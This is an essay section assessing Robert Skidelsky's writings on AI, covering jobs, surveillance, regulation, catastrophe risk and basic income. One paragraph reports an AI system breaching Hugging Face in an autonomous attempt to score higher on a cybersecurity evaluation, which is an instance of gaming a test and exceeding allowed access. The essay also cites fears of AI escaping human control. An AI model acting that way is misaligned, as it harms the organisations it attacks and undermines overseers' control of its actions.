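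Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human. Judges who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time. The study's judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of tests when the researchers told it to play an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% without that instruction.

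GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after Skidelsky's column, did much worse. Without a character to play, it fooled the judges 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The ChatGPT of April 2023 would almost certainly have failed the same test. Skidelsky was right about where the technology was heading, but he announced the result about two years early.

### The bubble and the 300 million jobs

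Skidelsky opened *Creeping Toward Dystopia* (2023) by comparing the AI boom to the Dutch tulip craze of the 1630s and the South Sea Bubble of 1720. He called a bust "inevitable" and expected the boom to leave "only mountains of debt" instead of new assets.

Skidelsky published this column on 25 May 2023. The day before, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, had reported quarterly revenue of $7.2 billion. In November 2025 it reported $57.0 billion, about eight times as much, and anyone who had taken the column as advice to sell did badly.

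Those figures do not rule out a bubble. Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending, and in any boom the suppliers prosper until their customers run short of money. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on what the customers eventually earn from it. Skidelsky gave no date for the bust, so it could still come.

The claim that nothing but debt will remain is much weaker. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre whose chips last five years, and earns $1.5 billion a year from it after running costs. It recovers $7.5 billion, so someone loses at least $2.5 billion. The investment was a mistake, but customers still got five years' use from the chips. Investors in telecoms lost fortunes after 2000, but the fibre-optic cables they had paid for kept carrying internet traffic. AI chips go out of date faster than cables, so a crash might leave less behind this time, but it would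 still leave more than debt.

The rest of the column also depends on AI having some value. A few paragraphs after predicting that the boom would create no assets, Skidelsky warned that AI could replace skilled workers and help governments control their citizens, which it could do only if it were useful.

Skidelsky cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that "as many as 300 million jobs are at risk of being automated". The bank's paper, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), made a milder claim. It estimated how much of the work in each occupation generative AI could do and expressed the worldwide total as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. If AI can do a quarter of the work of four accountants, that counts as one job, even if all four stay employed.

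The economists expected AI to help most of the affected workers rather than replace them. They estimated that about 7% of US employment was in occupations where AI could replace workers and 63% in occupations where it would complement them, with the other 30% largely unaffected. As in 2019, Skidelsky mistook an estimate of what machines could do for a forecast of job losses.

### Autonomous machines and human autonomy

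*Creeping Toward Dystopia* devoted one paragraph to jobs. Skidelsky thought that "the real danger" was that people would use AI "to undermine human autonomy", and that tech leaders were wrong to worry about AI becoming autonomous itself. Companies and governments that want to control people's behaviour need only a machine that sorts through messages, movements and purchases faster than clerks can, not a conscious or superhuman one, and such machines already existed.

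In May Skidelsky stressed that machines still lacked self-awareness and the ability to make informed decisions. This was a change of emphasis from the previous month, when he had written, perhaps with some irony, that the singularity, the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, was "almost upon us".

He was right that AI can be dangerous without either, but the danger he played down does not require them. In 2026 Axios reported that a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came out of an AI system's "autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training.

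Both dangers can be real, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other. Perfectly obedient AI would never break into a company on its own initiative, but it would carry out a secret police force's orders without hesitation, whereas human informers and officers sometimes refuse. Solving the problem that concerned the tech leaders would therefore leave the danger that worries Skidelsky in place, and might increase it.

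### Will Western surveillance come to resemble China's?

Skidelsky's case for expecting this starts with Shoshana Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism, in which companies gather data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American security agencies wanted the same data, so they encouraged the companies that could supply it. Once governments have the technology, only law and politics limit what they do with it. China has few of these limits and has built what he called the world's most pervasive system of electronic surveillance. Western countries have more limits, but they tend to put security first when they feel threatened. He concluded that rivalry with China could make the West more like it.

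Skidelsky's example of business and government working together was Palantir, a data-analytics company that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. Thiel had reportedly persuaded the Trump administration to give it lucrative military contracts. But one of its largest Army contracts of those years followed a lawsuit that Palantir won before Trump took office. The company sued the Army in 2016 for failing to consider commercial software as the law required, and got the contract in 2019.

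Palantir is also a poor example of Zuboff's idea, since it mostly sells software for analysing data that its customers already hold. She wrote mainly about companies such as Google and Facebook, which collect the data themselves. Two weeks after Skidelsky's column, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released better evidence for his argument, a report by its advisers on the data that intelligence agencies buy from commercial sellers. The advisers found that this data included sensitive information on nearly everyone, of a kind that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting particular people.

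Skidelsky wrote that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, would restrict practices such as predictive policing but exempt national security, defence and military uses. The final Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. It excludes AI that governments use exclusively for those three purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates it.

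Legislators also weakened some of the limits on ordinary policing, which is roughly the pattern Skidelsky described. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all live facial recognition in public places. The final Act lets police use it to search for missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Police may not rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but they may still use software to predict where crimes will happen.

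It is still a long way from China's. The Act bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them badly in unrelated matters as a result. It exempts national security because the EU's treaties leave that to the member states, a less sinister reason than he implied. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, although it accepted that states may intercept in bulk with proper safeguards.

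Skidelsky knew that such checks mattered and thought they were weakening. The protest bill he had opposed became law three weeks before the column appeared. But convergence is a claim about how far the checks will weaken, and he offered no way to measure that.

In February 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Skidelsky would have predicted the demand, but his account of business and government growing together does not easily explain the refusal. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law.

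## From late 2023 on: AI catastrophe, regulation, basic income and the meaning of work

Skidelsky's book *The Machine Age*, published in November 2023, tells three stories about how machines affect people's jobs, freedom and chances of survival. His columns up to 2019 had dealt with jobs, and those from the spring of 2023 mainly with freedom. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*, published on 19 December 2023, Skidelsky turned to survival and tried to connect it with the old argument about who gains from machines.

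### Weavers, horses and rogue AI

The column starts with the handloom weavers. The economist Nassau Senior advised them to "get out of that branch of production", and over the following decades they did. Skidelsky wrote that mechanisation eventually made British workers richer but was bad for horses, whose numbers fell sharply once trains and motor vehicles could do their work.

He did not say why people might now fare like the horses. The likely reason is that weavers' children could learn to do things that looms could not, whereas a horse could do little except pull. Once an engine could pull for less than the horse's feed cost, few people had a reason to keep the horse. Skidelsky (2025), in *Humans and Machines*, later applied this reasoning to people. In the past, workers whose jobs were automated moved to jobs that had not been automated. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that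 can do any mental task a person can, could take the new jobs as well.

This argument is better than the one he made in 2013, when he only extended a trend, because he now gives a reason for the old pattern to break. But customers sometimes want a person to do the work. In an August 2024 column, Skidelsky himself wrote that most people prefer live performance to recordings because the audience is part of the production. Unlike horses, people can also vote themselves a share of what the machines produce.

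In December 2023 Skidelsky thought public concern had moved from jobs to the prospect of a superintelligence "going rogue". He quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who feared that an AI might learn to improve itself repeatedly, escape human control and begin "setting its own goals".

### Two ways of restraining AI

Skidelsky saw two ways to keep AI in line with human goals. One was for governments to restrict the sale and use of harmful products, as some had done with driverless cars and facial recognition. He expected this to fail because people no longer agree on what counts as harm, nobody can tell who is responsible for harmful content, and the rules usually come too late.

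Alternatively, governments could stop companies from developing dangerous products. Skidelsky thought that competition between companies and between countries made this extremely difficult, and added that "curbing demand is more complicated than restricting supply". But forbidding a company to build a model restricts supply. To curb demand, a government would have to make people want less AI, perhaps by taxing its use or persuading them that they could do without it.

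His objection about harm is weakest for human extinction, where the column most needs it. People argue about whether a chatbot should repeat an insult, but hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be harmful. He also overstated the difficulty of holding providers accountable when he called it "virtually impossible". Ten days before the column appeared, European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. If rules on use come too late, that is a reason to regulate development.

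That leaves competition. Skidelsky's evidence for it was the turmoil at OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Skidelsky wrote that the directors had reportedly feared that AI could lead to human extinction. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. But safety was still relevant, because one of the directors, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures.

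Altman's return to OpenAI supports Skidelsky's argument better than his dismissal does. OpenAI had a non-profit board so that someone could overrule its commercial interests. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave way. One company's restraint achieves little if its employees can carry on the same work elsewhere. That is an argument for rules that bind every company, but Skidelsky concluded that "merely regulating AI is not enough".

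### Neo-Luddism and redistribution

He also wanted a public debate about neo-Luddism and redistribution. He used "neo-Luddism" to mean asking whether a new technology serves people, and who gains from it, before accepting it. A neo-Luddite might ask why rich societies that already produce enough for everyone still try to maximise growth. Skidelsky answered that these societies do not share their wealth fairly, and that "technological innovation" is often a polite name for letting the rich move capital from industry into finance and keep the benefits of automation.

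He did not explain how sharing the benefits would make a catastrophe less likely. In the earlier example of two AI laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma, a 50% tax on their gains would halve every score, so each would still do better by racing than by pausing, whatever the other did. A tax high enough to deter investors would slow the race, but only in the countries that imposed it.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Can We Avoid a Franken-Future with AI?*, in autumn 2024, Skidelsky made a more modest claim. He said redistribution would make people more content and less drawn to conspiracy theories. It would not solve "the existential problems that loom ahead", but would leave politicians better able to deal with them. That is plausible, but it is much less than preventing an apocalypse.

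### Did he think superintelligence was possible?

Skidelsky's statements on AI catastrophe are hard to reconcile. In April 2023 he wrote that the singularity was "almost upon us", and in May that autonomous AI was not the real danger. In *The Machine Age*, he dismissed superintelligence with the words "Science tells us that we cannot create such a being". Yet in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* (Skidelsky, 2023), a lecture to promote the book, he warned that people would "sooner rather than later" lose control of what they had created. By December he found an AI-induced apocalypse "increasingly plausible".

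*The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023), a review in The Spectator, answered the sentence about science with "No it doesn't". It argued that true AI did not exist yet, so the only science of it was the one its would-be makers were still working out. This is a good objection, because Skidelsky had no scientific law that rules out a machine that outthinks people. Physicists can rule out a perpetual-motion machine because it would break a known law.

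The book is also inconsistent on this point. O'Connell (2023), in *The techno-optimist fallacy*, quotes a passage in which Skidelsky complains that Silicon Valley's utopians see the risk of "super-intelligent AIs run berserk" but will not propose shutting AI down before that happens. That complaint would be odd if science had shown such AI to be impossible.

Most of these statements can be reconciled if he meant to rule out only conscious machines, not dangerous ones. Skidelsky (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?*, argued that machines process information without producing knowledge, and that calling them intelligent abandons the distinction in kind between them and people. On this view, a machine can never be a superior being but can still do enormous damage. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and nobody thinks it was aware of playing chess.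 A machine could likewise break into a power grid without being aware of doing so.

This reading leaves Skidelsky no reason to dismiss superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, because Bostrom's definition, which Skidelsky quoted, is about how well a system performs and does not require consciousness. The reading also conflicts with his statement in the same 2024 essay that the arrival of machine self-awareness, sooner or later, "cannot be in doubt". He was partly setting out a materialist argument that he rejected, but he did not make clear where it ended and his own opinion began. He was more consistent in believing that AI could be disastrous than in saying what kind of AI could cause a disaster.

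### The Post Office scandal

In January 2024 Skidelsky wrote about a disaster that did not involve AI. The British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and people who ran local branches soon complained that it showed shortfalls that did not exist. Managers prosecuted them instead of fixing the system. According to Skidelsky (2024), in *Britain's Post Office Scandal and the Rule of Law*, courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people, although the Post Office knew about the flaws as early as 2003. Some went to prison, and at least four killed themselves. The government announced emergency legislation only after a television drama caused an outcry, and by then the courts had overturned just 93 convictions.

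Skidelsky blamed the rule that courts should treat the computer's figures as correct unless there was clear evidence against them. In effect, he wrote, the rule presumed the software innocent and the defendants guilty. The Post Office could also prosecute without going through the police, and it paid investigators bonuses tied to the money they recovered.

Until 2000, English law required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records to show that it had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement at about the time the Post Office was installing Horizon. Skidelsky had complained a month earlier that rules on technology tend to come too late, but in this case Parliament removed a useful rule that was already in place.

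In his later interview with the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Skidelsky said that "no one really knew" the machine was faulty, although his column says that the Post Office did know. He used the case to argue that people cannot hold anyone accountable for systems they do not understand. The remedy depends on which account is right. Courts can require managers to disclose faults they know about and hide, but if nobody understands a system, the safest course may be to stop relying on it.

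### Paying for a basic income

Project Syndicate interviewed Skidelsky in February 2024, and The Jordan Times reprinted the interview as *Keynes, AI and the future of work* (2024). He named three risks from AI: that it would make people redundant, take away their freedom and perhaps drive them to extinction. To address redundancy, he proposed taxing the wealthy heavily enough to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He said everyone should have a right to unearned income, not only those who live off their investments.

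Skidelsky had supported a basic income for more than a decade. According to BIEN, an international network that promotes the idea, he endorsed it in a May 2011 column because the economy needed less labour after the financial crisis. In *Playing by the Rules*, Skidelsky (2013) argued against tying the payment to work, which he thought the economist Paul Krugman wanted to do. He wrote that topping up "non-existent wages" makes no sense if the jobs are disappearing.

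Opponents of a basic income say that people would stop working. Robert and Edward Skidelsky replied in 2012, as BIEN reported, that this would be a benefit if the aim is good lives and not growth. After Swiss voters rejected a basic income by 77% to 23% in June 2016, Skidelsky (2016) also argued in *Basic Income Revisited* that if unearned income were bound to demoralise people, "we would want to abolish all inherited income".

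The comparison with heirs shows that people can live well on unearned money, but not how many would give up work. A society can also support a few idle heirs more easily than millions of idle adults. In an American experiment that Altman helped to fund, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Those people worked one to two hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. The difference was small, but the payments were temporary and few people could have lived on them alone.

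Skidelsky said in 2016 that the very rich had taken most of the productivity gains of the previous 30 years, and that reversing even part of this would fund a "modest initial basic income". A rough calculation for a country about the size of Britain supports this, but only if the income is modest. Paying 50 million adults £10,000 a year costs £500 billion. If the richest tenth own £6 trillion between them, a 2% annual wealth tax raises £120 billion, or £2,400 per adult, assuming nobody avoids it. Covering the full £10,000 would take a tax of more than 8% a year, which is faster than most fortunes grow. The real cost would be smaller, because the payment could replace some benefits and well-off people would return much of theirs in tax.

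He also expected automation to make a basic income easier to afford, since profits rise when machines replace paid workers. But the government may be unable to tax the people who receive those profits. If British firms replace their staff with American AI, much of the gain will go to shareholders in the United States.

### Work for money and work for its own sake

People who lose their jobs lose more than their pay. In *The Machine Age*, Skidelsky criticised Keynes for treating work purely as a cost, when it is "both a curse and the condition of a meaningful life". To explain the difference, he said in the 2024 interview that the ancient Greeks distinguished *negotium*, working because one needs the money, from *otium*, which he translated as "self-realisation through work".

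Both words are Latin. *Otium* means leisure, and *negotium*, or business, is the absence of it. Greek has a similar pair in *scholē*, the source of the English "school", and *ascholia*. The correction doesn't weaken his argument. Educated Greeks and Romans valued leisure partly because it gave them time for study and conversation, which is close to how Keynes hoped his grandchildren would use their free time. Many of them had this leisure because slaves did the work, and Skidelsky wanted machines to make it possible for everyone.

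A basic income may not be enough. In 2016 Skidelsky called it "morally obtuse" to argue that living without a job must be demoralising. In 2025 he wrote that Keynes had overlooked jobs as a source of identity, and that people might therefore resist joblessness "even if compensated". Both remarks can be true, because an heir chooses to live without a job, while a translator whose employer replaces her with software has no choice, even if a basic income pays her rent.

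Shorter hours deal with this better, because everyone keeps a job. In 2025 Skidelsky suggested combining the two policies, with taxes on wealth to pay for "replacement incomes for scaled-down jobs". When he proposed work-sharing in 2013, he did not say who would make up the lost pay. The employer could not do it alone. In the earlier factory example, even a tax that took the employer's whole saving from the machine would leave each worker £50 a week short, and other taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

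### After the column ended

The last piece Skidelsky listed on his website as a Project Syndicate column is dated 17 October 2024 and is about immigration to Europe. He continued to write elsewhere and had articles in The Spectator and The American Conservative in March 2026, the month before he died.

A month after that last column, Skidelsky (2024) gave a lecture, *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, at Bard College in New York State. He compared Mary Shelley's scientist with John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on both computers and nuclear weapons, and with today's transhumanists, who hope to go beyond human limits through technology. He named Bostrom and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill as their leaders. By his account, they begin with the utilitarian idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of people not yet born, and infer that the present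 generation counts for little because most people who will ever live are in the future. He said they then equate the value of the universe with the amount of intelligence in it, and conclude that superintelligent machines should replace humanity.

The weak step in this argument is the one from welfare to intelligence, which a utilitarian need not take. Someone who wants future people to be happy has good reason to prevent machines from replacing them. Skidelsky was more convincing when he asked how anyone could give a superintelligence the right moral rules when people themselves disagree about morality. But he concluded that the concern today should be "the AIs we already have or know how to make", not conscious ones, and asked whether governments could stop some lines of research by refusing to fund them.

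In *Humans and Machines*, which a friend posted online with his permission in July 2025, Skidelsky discussed AI's effects on jobs, health, social life and politics, then called its use in war "the most frightening part of my tale". Governments might accept limits on civilian AI for the common good, he argued, but they would drop them if they thought an enemy was getting ahead. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons worked, to some extent, because inspectors could identify the weapons. AI is harder to inspect because armed forces use it in almost everything, from drones to hacking to command systems.

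Skidelsky (2025) had put the conclusion more starkly in May, writing in *Robots as Weapons of War* that the world could have an arms race or safe AI, "but not both at the same time". This seems too strong given the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and went on building missiles. In November 2024, three days before the Bard lecture, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of checking, which is Skidelsky's point about inspection, but it shows that rivals can recognise a shared danger while they compete. Skidelsky himself had said that the nuclear powers agreed on rules only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly killed everyone, and he did not want to wait for another crisis like it.

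At the end of the July essay he described himself as a neo-Luddite. In 2013 he had wanted to use machines to give people more free time. Now he thought that innovation had "reached the point of diminishing returns", and that people should enjoy what they already had instead of preparing to destroy it. He asked readers how many of the improvements of the last fifty years they could imagine doing without. Many people could probably give up their smartphones, but people with HIV need the effective drugs that arrived in the 1990s, before which the infection was usually fatal.
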